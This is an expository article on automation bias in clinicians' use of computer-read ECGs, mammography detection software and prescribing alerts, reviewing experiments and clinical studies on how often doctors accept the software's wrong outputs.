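# Automation bias in computer-read ECGs, prescribing alerts and mammography software before deep learning

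## Automation bias and the three computer aids

Automation bias is relying on a computer's output instead of searching and checking for oneself, and so repeating the computer's errors. Psychologists coined the term after watching pilots in highly automated cockpits, but the bias can occur wherever a machine supplies an answer and a person remains responsible for it. Medicine had several such machines well before deep learning, the neural-network method behind most medical AI since the mid-2010s. Electrocardiographs had long printed a suggested diagnosis on the tracing. From about 2000, radiologists could use software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, and over the same years doctors switched to prescribing on computers that displayed an alert when an order looked dangerous. All three are forms of clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians advice, alerts or suggested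 diagnoses about particular patients.

Hospitals bought these aids to prevent mistakes, and the aids often do. In *Automation bias*, a systematic review, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observed that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it can introduce. Researchers divide these errors into two types, according to what the computer did wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the computer did not flag it, as when a doctor orders two drugs that interact dangerously, sees no alert, and assumes the combination is safe. A commission error is acting on wrong computer output, as when a doctor starts a blood thinner because the machine printed "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke) on the tracing of a healthy heart. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*,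 Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) also counted a commission error whenever a participant left out a safe medicine because of a false alert.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count a mistake that follows bad computer advice as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction, for example, shows the bias only if the instruments plainly contradicted it. In the clinic, the evidence is usually available in the tracing, the image, the patient's record or a reference work, but the mental work of checking it, which researchers call verification complexity, varies a great deal. Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who look at it and follow the computer anyway. Researchers cannot separate these two groups in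 an experiment that records only the final answer.

Writers often confuse automation bias with a related idea, automation complacency, which means poor monitoring of a machine by someone whose other tasks compete for attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article for clinicians, people are least likely to catch the errors of imperfect decision support when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and at the end of a shift. Complacency concerns how well a person monitors the machine over time, while automation bias concerns what the person decides. One missed event can be an instance of both.

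### From the cockpit to an account of attention

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, and her colleagues reported a study of how pilots responded to a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% of them did so. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% shut down the wrong engine.

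Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka developed the idea over the following years, and medical papers still quote their 1996 definition. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term in *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in simulated flights, as omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. On this view, people save effort where they can, and accepting a machine's answer is an easy way to do so.

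That definition assumes that the aid causes the lapse, but people who watch dials may miss things without one. Skitka and her colleagues tested the assumption in an experiment published in 1999, which she described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced these events and displayed the response to make. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

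Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid still helped overall. Students who used it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. By Skitka's averages, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held, an aid that failed about one time in five would have left the students no better off than having none. This is a rough guide at best, since they would presumably rely less on so poor an aid. The percentages should not be applied to hospitals, because undergraduates using a joystick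 are very different from cardiologists. The study's design, which compares performance on the same events with and without the aid, can be used there.

Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, nor did telling students that they must verify every instruction or putting the word "Verify" on the display. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but omission errors did not change.

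Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined the research on complacency and bias, arguing that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Roughly, people pay less attention to the raw information because the aid has usually been right, and the habit strengthens each time nothing goes wrong. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's result slightly weakens the last conclusion, because her training cut commission errors by about a third, though her trained students still followed more than two of every six wrong instructions.

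Lyell and colleagues note that in some human-factors experiments, people made commission errors even after consulting all the information they needed to avoid them. The attention account can also explain this finding, because people can look at information without taking it in. If that happens in clinics too, then opening the drug reference or glancing at the tracing is not the same as checking it, and a rule that clinicians must look will help less than intended.

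Most of the theory of automation bias came from people doing several tasks at once, whereas a doctor reading an ECG may be doing only that. Doing a single task doesn't offer much protection, however. The systematic review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found the bias in single tasks as well, typically in diagnosis rather than monitoring.

### How the three aids produce their output

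An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a repeating series of waves, which doctors label P, Q, R, S and T. A program in the ECG machine finds where each wave begins and ends, measures the waves and the intervals between them, applies diagnostic criteria to the measurements, and prints a diagnostic statement, called the computer interpretation, on the tracing. The statement can be wrong because the program measured badly, as it may with a small, flat P wave, or because its criteria are poor. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* (Katoh, Yashima and colleagues, 2021), a Japanese task force's report, gives examples of errors. One machine printed "acute myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) for a healthy man of 37 at an employment check-up. Another missed atrial fibrillation in a man of 71, who went home with a follow-up appointment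 a year away. A woman of 50 with dizziness and a heart rate of 35 had complete heart block, but the machine printed a mild conduction delay; she later needed a pacemaker.

False alarms are the more common error, which Katoh and colleagues attribute to designers setting broad criteria to avoid missing something serious. They also report that experts re-read 50,000 consecutive check-up tracings and found the program's diagnosis inappropriate in 1,108 (2.2%), with false infarction the most frequent error. People at check-ups are mostly well, so the rate among hospital patients could be quite different. Manufacturers do not disclose many of their detailed algorithms, so a doctor often cannot find out why a particular statement appeared. The doctor's job is to treat the statement as provisional and read the tracing, and Katoh and colleagues consider a second reading by an expert essential.

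Computer-aided detection (CAD) software searches mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, for regions that resemble cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits or dense masses. It scores each region and marks those above a threshold as prompts for the reader, the clinician who judges the mammogram. Lowering the threshold raises the software's sensitivity (the share of diseased cases correctly picked out) but reduces its specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly left alone). False prompts are routine. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009) cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Cancers with no prompt are rarer, because screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so readers dismiss false prompts daily but get almost no practice at noticing a missing one. Readers are supposed to judge every prompt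 on its merits and keep any suspicious finding of their own that the software left unmarked. American rules require them to read the images before they see the prompts.

A prescribing system compares each order, as the doctor enters it, with stored drug knowledge and with whatever other medicines, allergies and diagnoses the patient's record lists. When the order matches a rule, an alert appears. In the simulated system that Lyell and colleagues built for their experiment, the alert gave a general warning and then the details, with a link to a standard drug reference. The prescriber could remove the drug or override the alert with a reason. Such a system can wrongly alert against a safe drug or fail to alert for a dangerous one, perhaps because the database lacks the rule or nobody entered the allergy. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases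 Prescribing Errors*, hold that clinicians are obliged to ensure that prescriptions are safe, and give looking the drug up in a reference as one way to do it when in doubt. A false alert names the drug to look up, but a prescriber has no such cue when an alert is missing, and would have to check every order as though the system were not there.

### Telling the computer's effect from an ordinary mistake

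Agreement with a wrong computer reading is not enough to show automation bias, because some doctors might have made the same error without the computer. Suppose 100 doctors read a normal ECG on which the machine has printed "old infarction", and 40 of them agree with it. If 30 of another 100 doctors with similar training make the same diagnosis when nothing is printed on the tracing, the printed diagnosis accounts for about 10 of the 40 errors. If only 5 do, it accounts for about 35.

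This kind of overlap should be common because programs and doctors rely on many of the same criteria. A tired junior doctor could misread the 37-year-old's tracing, with its low R waves and slightly raised ST segments, as easily as the program did. The same subtraction applies to the engine fire, where 75% of pilots followed the faulty checklist but 25% would probably have shut down the wrong engine anyway.

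The basic measure of automation bias is how far accuracy with wrong computer output falls below accuracy in the control condition, which is the same task without the output. The comparison matters even more for omission errors than for commission errors, because the cancers that software leaves unmarked may well be the faint ones, which readers miss more often with or without a computer. A study that reports only how many unmarked cancers its readers missed has mostly measured how hard the cancers were to detect.

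Some researchers use each clinician as their own control. The clinician answers alone, sees the computer's advice, and answers again. The researchers then count how often a correct answer became incorrect, which is called a switch to wrong or, in some papers, a "negative consultation". If 70 of 100 doctors are right at first and 7 of them switch, the rate is 7% of all the doctors or 10% of those who were right at first, so it matters which denominator a paper uses. The count also leaves out doctors who were wrong at first and felt reassured by wrong advice, some of whom might have corrected themselves on a second look without it.

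This design probably also understates automation bias on wards, because it counts how often people switch answers after they have already interpreted the ECG themselves. On a ward, the computer's diagnosis is on the tracing before the doctor picks it up, so the doctor can accept it without doing that work.

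## Residents reading ECGs with the computer's diagnosis printed on them

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) reported a trial that was closer to ward practice, because the computer's diagnosis, when provided, was visible from the start. Between February and June 2001 in Pittsburgh, 30 internal-medicine residents (doctors training in general hospital medicine, not cardiology) read 23 ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation.

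The trial was a randomised two-period crossover, so every resident worked under both conditions, one after the other. The researchers formed matched pairs of residents and randomly assigned them to the two orders. Because each resident served as their own control, differences in skill between residents can't be mistaken for an effect of the computer. Randomising the order stops practice or fatigue from favouring one condition.

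Cardiologists set the gold standard by deciding which findings, such as atrial fibrillation or an old infarction, each tracing showed. Experts blinded to the experimental condition then judged whether the residents had interpreted each finding correctly. Scoring each finding separately gives partial credit, so a resident who spots an infarction but misses a conduction fault on the same tracing is half right.

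| Measure | Without the computer's text | With the computer's text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings: read correctly | 48.9% | 55.4% | +6.5 points |
| Computer right: read correctly | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 points |
| Computer wrong: read correctly | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 points |
| Computer wrong: resident agreed with it | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 points |

The computer's text helped residents on average (p < 0.0001). The clearest evidence of automation bias is in the last row. Residents agreed with a wrong statement about two-thirds of the time when they saw it and about one-third of the time when they didn't, so the printed text accounts for roughly half of the agreement among residents who saw it.

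The loss of accuracy is much smaller, at 8.4 points, and less certain. If wrong text had no effect on accuracy, a difference at least this large would still turn up in about 13% of such trials (p = 0.131). Wrong text could double the rate of agreement with so little loss of accuracy partly because the two measures overlap. With the text in view, 48.3% of answers were correct and 67.7% agreed with the wrong statement, which adds up to more than 100%. A resident could evidently name the true finding and accept a false one as well, for example by correctly reporting atrial fibrillation and then adding the "old infarction" that the machine had printed. Other residents would probably have been wrong anyway, and the printed text only changed which mistake they made. Accuracy on the true findings therefore understates the commission errors, because a false diagnosis added to a correct reading can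 still lead to tests.

The overall rate without the computer, 48.9%, is lower than the unaided rate in either subgroup. An ordinary average of the two could not be that low, so either the researchers' statistical model adjusted the estimates or some findings belonged to neither subgroup. Any such findings were most likely ones that the printout did not mention, on which the residents seem to have done badly even unaided.

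### How often the computer has to be right

Printing the computer's diagnosis on every ECG makes residents more accurate when the computer is right and less accurate when it is wrong, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the computer is right. If *G* is the accuracy gained when it is right, *L* the accuracy lost when it is wrong, and *p* the share of findings on which it is right, the average change in accuracy is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

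In the Pittsburgh trial, *G* was 15.0 points and *L* was 8.4. The break-even point is 8.4/23.4, or about 36%, so these residents would have gained on average from a program that was right on little more than a third of findings. The break-even point is low because correct text led residents to the right answer on about a third of the findings they would otherwise have got wrong (15.0 of 46.9 points), while wrong text led them to the wrong answer on only about one in seven of those they would have got right (8.4 of 56.7). Given the uncertainty in the trial, the true *L* could easily be larger, and if it were twice as large, the break-even point would rise to about 53%.

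The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. In practice, missing a minor conduction delay may do no harm, while a false diagnosis of infarction can put a healthy person in hospital. If an error caused by the computer does *k* times as much harm as preventing an error does good, the break-even point becomes *kL*/(*G* + *kL*), which is about 74% for *k* = 5.

Published error rates for ECG programs fall on both sides of that figure. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) found that about 39% of automatic interpretations were wrong in a set of 526 ECGs. At that error rate, the Pittsburgh figures still imply an average gain of about six points if all errors count equally, but the gain vanishes once *k* reaches about 2.8. For the Japanese check-up tracings, where experts found only 2.2% of diagnoses inappropriate, the gain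 would vanish only if *k* reached about 80. These estimates are rough, because Kraik and colleagues and the Japanese experts counted wrong interpretations rather than wrong findings. They still suggest that the same printed text could be a clear benefit at an employment check-up and a doubtful one on a ward full of heart patients.

The formula also assumes that *G* and *L* are fixed. But doctors who learn that a program is usually right will probably check it less, so each remaining error will mislead more of them. An improved program would then have a larger *L* as well as a larger *p*. The formula has no term for findings on which the computer printed nothing, so it leaves out omission errors.

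In this trial, the computer's mistakes did not fall on especially hard tracings. Unaided residents read 56.7% of findings correctly where the computer was wrong and 53.1% where it was right. They could therefore catch many of the computer's errors, which they must be able to do for a rule to read the tracing first to work.

### Earlier experiments and their averages

Before the Pittsburgh trial, researchers had mostly asked whether the computer's text helped doctors overall. That is a reasonable question for a buyer, but an overall result tends to hide what happens when the text is wrong.

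In *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (1995), Hillson, Connelly and Liu gave 40 family physicians and general internists from clinics around Minneapolis and St Paul ten short case histories, each based on a real visit and accompanied by an ECG. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received ECGs with the computer's report, and the other half received the same ECGs without it. Doctors who had the reports agreed more often with the diagnosis made in the original case. Most of this difference came from two cases in which the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it. But doctors with the reports were also more likely to make diagnoses that matched the reports when the reports were wrong.

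With the computer's report, the residents also spent an average of 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG, or about 45 seconds instead of a minute. Saving time is one reason to buy such a program, but the experiment can't show which part of the work the residents dropped. They may have skipped only measurements that the machine had already done well, which would do no harm, or they may have stopped looking once they saw a plausible diagnosis, in which case the time saved and the errors have the same cause.

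In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997) studied 22 cardiologists who each read 80 ECGs, and used 1,745 of the 1,760 readings. The ECGs formed 40 clinically matched pairs, with the computer's interpretation on one ECG in each pair. Matching is a sensible way to avoid the problem that a cardiologist may remember a tracing, though it relies on the two tracings being equally hard to read. With the computer's interpretation, the cardiologists took 28% less time on average and agreed better with an expert benchmark, and their false-positive rate did not rise.

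That last result is mildly reassuring about commission errors, because a cardiologist who copied the computer's false diagnoses would have had more false positives. It doesn't rule them out, because if the printed diagnosis was right on most tracings, it could have prevented enough false positives to offset the ones it caused. The cardiologists also knew they were being observed and may have read more carefully than usual.

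In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation by accident and emergency senior house officers?* (Goodacre, Webster and Morris, 2001), ten senior house officers, then the British term for junior hospital doctors, each interpreted 50 ECGs, 25 with the computer's report and 25 without. The researchers compared their answers with a gold standard from two experienced clinicians. The doctors made major errors on 18.4% of tracings with the report and 22.4% without it. They were completely correct on 41.6% with it and 36.4% without. Neither difference was statistically significant. The estimate for major errors is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly two-thirds in the odds of an error to a slight increase.

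The computer made major errors on only two of the 50 tracings (4%), so a doctor who copied every report would have made far fewer major errors than these doctors did with the report in front of them. Under-use of good advice was the larger problem. The study could hardly have detected automation bias, because only about ten of the 500 readings can have included a report with a major error, with ten doctors each seeing about half of the reports.

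Corabian (2002) reviewed the technology for the Canadian province of Alberta in *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, published shortly before the Pittsburgh results. She concluded that doctors had accepted the programs as an immediate and reasonably accurate aid for less experienced clinicians, but that the programs had not greatly improved the accuracy of human readings. One possible explanation is that, as in the Pittsburgh trial, a modest average gain can hide larger effects. The 6.5-point average gain there combines a gain of 15 points with a loss of about 8, and a different program or group of patients could change the average even if doctors behaved the same way.

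### Cardiology fellows and other fellows

The largest of these experiments came more than a decade later, from the University Hospital in Brno in the Czech Republic. For *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals in the Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017) recruited 15 junior cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other specialties, such as oncology and gastroenterology. The fellows were qualified doctors in specialist training, on average in their third year after medical school, and all 30 regularly worked in the emergency department.

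The fellows read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between readings. Three experienced cardiologists had agreed on the true diagnoses, and 23 tracings showed life-threatening conditions. In one phase the fellows had no computer diagnosis. In another, each tracing carried one proposed diagnosis, deliberately wrong on half of the tracings, and the fellow had to confirm it or write a different one. Half of the fellows did these two phases in the opposite order. In the last phase, each tracing came with four proposals, one of them correct, and the fellow had to pick one. Two cardiologists graded the 9,000 readings from correct to "dangerously incorrect". The last grade covered errors such as noticing a conduction fault but missing the acute infarction on the same tracing.

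When the single proposal was correct, cardiology fellows agreed with it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%. When it was wrong, cardiology fellows still agreed 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%. Unlike the Pittsburgh researchers, Novotny and colleagues did not report how often fellows reached the same wrong diagnosis without a proposal, so an unknown share of the agreement with wrong proposals was ordinary error.

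Bond and colleagues (2018), in *Automation bias in medicine*, reanalysed the same readings and reported that accuracy "dropped by 43.20% and 58.95%" in the two groups when the proposal was wrong. *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms* (2018), an abstract for a talk earlier that year, reports that cardiology fellows were right on 84.86% of readings with a correct proposal and 41.66% with a wrong one, and the other fellows on 86.38% and 27.43%. The drops are therefore in percentage points, measured from accuracy with a correct proposal, not from unaided accuracy. In the break-even calculation they are *G* + *L*, and much of each drop may reflect help from the correct proposals.

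The published odds ratios allow a rough estimate of how much correct proposals helped and wrong ones hurt. Novotny and colleagues reported that, compared with a wrong proposal, the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no proposal and 10.87 times as high with a correct one. Across the two groups, about 35% of readings were correct with a wrong proposal, which implies about 42% with no proposal and about 86% with a correct one. By this estimate, *L* is about 8 points, close to the Pittsburgh figure, *G* is about 43 points, and the break-even point falls to about 16%.

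I would not lean on that 16%.

The odds ratios come from a model that also adjusted for training and confidence. The test format favoured the computer, because a fellow who confirmed a correct proposal automatically gave a fully correct answer, while a fellow writing a diagnosis unaided could leave out a detail and be scored "almost correct".

Novotny and colleagues found that a reading was much more likely to be correct with a list of four proposals than with none, and suggested that manufacturers print several diagnoses to counter the influence of a single one. But the four-proposal phase has a similar weakness. Its lists always contained the right answer, which can't be guaranteed with a real program, and it always came last, after the fellows had seen every tracing twice. By the same rough arithmetic, about 70% of readings were correct with the list, which a program printing one diagnosis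 would match if it was right about 70% of the time.

Expertise protected readers to some extent. Cardiology fellows accepted fewer wrong proposals, although with 15 doctors in each group the difference could be chance (p = 0.13), and they were right more often when the proposal was wrong. Some of that second advantage comes from reading ECGs better in general, since they also outperformed the other group when no proposal was shown. When the proposal was correct, the gap between the groups disappeared. Proposals, right or wrong, made more difference to less skilled readers, and Bond and colleagues concluded that automation bias affects less expert physicians more. However, the groups differed little in experience, averaging 36 months against 28, and the study included no consultants.

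Brailer's results for cardiologists fit the idea that specialists use the text safely, but only on average, because the experiment did not analyze the wrong statements separately. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025), a study of 159,630 ECGs in practice, found that physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years 28.4%. The least experienced doctors accepted more readings than the 16-to-23-year group, as expected from the laboratory results, but so did the most senior. An accepted reading may be correct, so these rates don't show how often doctors should have intervened.

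In both groups in Brno, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, so a hospital could not rely on doctors to ask for help only when they felt unsure. The correlation between a fellow's confidence and accuracy was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Wrong proposals also made fellows less sure of answers they had got right. When cardiology fellows read a tracing correctly, their average confidence was 8.40 out of 10 if the proposal was correct and 7.76 if it was wrong. Bond and colleagues tried to predict which readings were correct from confidence, age, experience and specialty. Their best model was right 64.67% of the time, only about 6.6 points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

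### What a reading test leaves out

All of these experiments took place away from patients, and the differences from practice do not all push the result in one direction.

The most obvious difference from ward practice is that half the advice in the Brno study was wrong. That should make a doctor distrust the machine, so the study could understate how often ward doctors would follow a rare error. It could also overstate the harm in practice, because a program that is wrong less often has fewer chances to mislead anyone.

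Doctors on a ward also know something about the patient. Corabian noted that different conditions can produce the same ECG pattern, and that interpretation requires the patient's age, sex and symptoms. The Brno fellows had no such information, while Hillson's doctors had a short history and still agreed more with wrong reports. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation* (2021), students and residents read ECGs slightly more accurately when they had a case description, and the residents gained most. Context gives a doctor an independent reason to doubt the printout, for instance when it reports an infarction in someone who came for a routine check-up. But a description of chest pain might also make a false report of infarction more convincing.

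The Brno fellows had no time limit, which probably made it easier to check a proposed diagnosis than it would be on a night shift. But they could not consult a colleague or a reference work, and no patient would suffer if they were careless. In a hospital, a senior doctor may read the tracing again the next morning, though by then the junior doctor may have acted on it.

The gold standard depends on expert judgement. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of the evidence on human and computer readings, found that wrong readings seldom led to adverse outcomes for patients and that cardiologists disagreed substantially with one another. Another panel might therefore have allowed some of the "wrong" statements that residents accepted. This uncertainty affects the absolute accuracy figures more than the comparison between conditions, because the same standard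 applied with and without the computer's text.

In interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), most clinicians said they did not trust the computer's ECG readings, and several recalled teachers telling them to ignore the printout. Someone who ignored it would show no difference between the two conditions of the Pittsburgh trial. The interviewed clinicians were different doctors, more than twenty years later, so they may behave differently from the residents of 2001. They may also distrust the computer in general but still find a particular suggestion hard to disregard.

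A reading test records only the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) found that a wrong printout could change the treatment residents recommended even when it did not change how they read the tracing.

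## Wrong computer ECG diagnoses and the treatment that followed

For *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten recruited 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine at their teaching conferences. After hearing a short case, each resident drew a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts showed an ECG with a false computer interpretation, and the others showed the same ECG with no interpretation. The residents then read the ECG and chose a treatment. The paper calls the trial quasi-randomised, presumably because the order of the stack decided who got which version, but the residents could not see which version they were drawing.

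The patient in the case had chest pain. According to Little White Coats' *Article review* (2010), a doctor's summary of the paper, the false text raised the possibility of an infarction and ended with "ACUTE MI" (myocardial infarction) between rows of asterisks. Residents could call the ECG diagnostic of ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) or infarction, nondiagnostic, or normal. They could then recommend urgent revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart), full medical treatment for ischaemia, or minimal treatment. The correct answers were "nondiagnostic" and minimal treatment. The real patient had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart that can raise the ST segment much as an infarction does.

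Residents with and without the false text read the ECG in much the same way (p = 0.62). But 30% of those with the false text recommended revascularisation, compared with 10% of those without it (p = 0.01), a difference that the readings alone would not have shown.

One likely reason is that a reading records a category but not how sure the doctor is. A resident who thinks ischaemia is possible and one who is convinced of it may tick the same box, but the second is more likely to send the patient for a procedure. The results fit this explanation. Among the 48 residents who read the ECG as diagnostic of ischaemia or infarction, 54% of those with the false text recommended revascularisation, against 25% of those without it. Judging by the published percentages, about 20 of the roughly 21 residents who recommended revascularisation were among these 48. The false text therefore did most of its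 harm by making residents who had misread the ECG more willing to act on the mistake, and a count of switches to a wrong reading would leave these residents out.

A resident who suspects ischaemia and then sees "ACUTE MI" may feel that two opinions agree. But the resident and the program are looking at the same raised ST segments, which pericarditis can also cause, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

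The subgroup result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048). The similarity of the readings is also weak evidence, since a trial of 105 people could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points in how many called the ECG diagnostic. The trial therefore can't rule out a loss of accuracy as large as that of Tsai's residents, who lost about eight points when the text was wrong.

Southern and Arnsten used a single ECG, which is enough to show that false text can change treatment while barely changing readings, but not how often this happens. The ECG was difficult, and nearly half the residents misread it. It also came with a history of chest pain and one of the most alarming statements a machine can print. A false "old infarction" on the ECG of someone without symptoms would probably change treatment much less. The p-values describe how the result might vary with other residents,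 not with other ECGs. The residents also chose treatment on paper, where they didn't have to persuade a cardiologist to operate.

### From a false atrial fibrillation to a prescription

When a computer wrongly diagnoses atrial fibrillation, any doctor can act on the error by writing a prescription. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, which lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding. A patient without the arrhythmia takes on the bleeding risk with no benefit. A false diagnosis of atrial flutter, a related but more regular rhythm, can cause the same harm because doctors treat it with the same drugs.

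*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients on which the computer had printed atrial fibrillation. The researchers re-read the tracings and, where the computer was wrong, searched the patient's medical records for what happened next. The computer was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients, the doctor who ordered the ECG had not corrected the error. Doctors started inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the rhythm, in 39 patients and ordered unnecessary tests for 90.

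The paper also reports that 43 of the 382 patients (11%) received a final diagnosis of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation based on the wrong ECG, which may matter more in the long run. Because a paroxysmal arrhythmia comes and goes, a later normal ECG doesn't refute the diagnosis, so it is hard to remove.

The best evidence from primary care comes from Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*. Between January and June 2016, 31 health centres in the Kronoberg region of southern Sweden, all using the same ECG program, recorded 15,799 ECGs. The program diagnosed atrial fibrillation or flutter in 988 patients. Two experienced readers re-read one ECG per patient, and a third specialist checked the diagnoses they thought were wrong. The program was wrong in 89 patients, with errors in 27 of 80 flutter diagnoses (34%)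 and 62 of 908 fibrillation diagnoses (7%).

Lindow and colleagues found the records of 85 of the 89 patients, and 77 of those records contained the doctor's own interpretation. Doctors had corrected the computer in 41 cases and accepted its error in 36. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they did not need.

| Step | Bogun and colleagues, hospital | Lindow and colleagues, primary care |
|---|---|---|
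| Patients with the diagnosis on a printout | 1,085 | 988 |
| Computer wrong | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Doctor did not correct it | 92 (24% of errors) | 36 (47% of the 77 errors with a recorded reading) |
| Patient received an inappropriate drug | 39 (42% of uncorrected errors) | 12 (33% of uncorrected errors) |
| Inappropriate drug, as a share of the top row | 3.6% | 1.2% |

Most of the computer's errors did not lead to a wrong prescription. In the hospital study, doctors corrected 76% of the errors, and 58% of the remaining ones led to no drug. In Sweden, doctors corrected 53%, and 67% of the remaining ones led to no anticoagulant. The Swedish doctors missed about twice as large a share of the errors, but a smaller share of their patients received the wrong drug because the program made fewer errors. The error rates per patient differed partly because Bogun and colleagues included about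 two ECGs per patient, so each patient had more than one chance of a false diagnosis, while the Swedish researchers included only one. Per ECG, the error rates were 19% in the hospital study and 9% in Sweden.

The share of errors that doctors accept also depends on the denominator. Twelve of the 89 Swedish patients had no recorded reading. The share accepted would be 40% if doctors had corrected the computer in all 12 cases and 54% if they had corrected it in none. Similarly, Lindow and colleagues cite the earlier study as finding a change in management in 42% of patients, which matches 39 of the 92 whose doctors did not correct the error. Among all 382 patients with a false diagnosis, management changed in 10%.

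Doctors also sent ten of the Swedish patients to an emergency department and one for cardioversion, a procedure that restores normal rhythm, usually with an electric shock. The researchers found no major bleeds among the twelve patients on anticoagulants, but this is weak evidence about the risk. Lindow and colleagues put the rate of major bleeding on these drugs at 2.9 to 4.3 per 100 patients per year, so they would expect at most about half a bleed among twelve patients treated for a year. Five of the twelve later got a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment, and may have stopped treatment sooner.

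Smulyan (2018), in *The Computerized ECG*, puts the number of computer interpretations in the United States at more than 100 million a year. At that volume, a rate of 12 wrong prescriptions in 15,799 ECGs would amount to about 76,000 a year. This figure illustrates scale but is a poor forecast, because American hospitals use other programs, see sicker patients and often have a cardiologist check the reading.

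A Korean hospital study had more favourable results. For *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2012), Bae, Lee and colleagues had two cardiologists re-read 10,279 ECGs. The computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation on 98 and missed it on 119. Of these 217 errors, 17 (7.8%) went uncorrected, and no patient suffered serious harm. But the researchers also counted an error as corrected if a repeat computer reading got it right, so some of the corrections came from the computer rather than from clinicians.

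Bogun and Lindow started from tracings on which the computer had printed the arrhythmia, so they could find only commission errors, not missed cases like these 119. A patient whose fibrillation the computer missed, and who went without an anticoagulant and later had a stroke, would not be in either study. In the Korean hospital, the computer missed about one in eight of the ECGs that showed atrial fibrillation.

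### Deference, lack of skill, or an unread tracing

Medical writers sometimes cite these studies as proof that doctors defer to computers. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), an article about language models as medical consultants, includes the results of Bogun and colleagues among its evidence that automation bias is well documented in healthcare. The studies show that doctors let false diagnoses stand, but not why. The doctor may have trusted the printout over the tracing, studied the tracing and misread it as atrial fibrillation, or never looked at the tracing. Only trusting the printout, and in some cases not looking, would be automation bias.

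Lack of skill must explain some of the errors. Just over half of the false diagnoses in Sweden involved extra heartbeats, which make the rhythm irregular, much as fibrillation does. Lindow and colleagues note that several were hard to spot, and show an ECG in which small P waves, the sign of a normal rhythm, are clearest in a single lead. The primary-care doctors asked a cardiologist in nine cases, and the cardiologist corrected the diagnosis every time.

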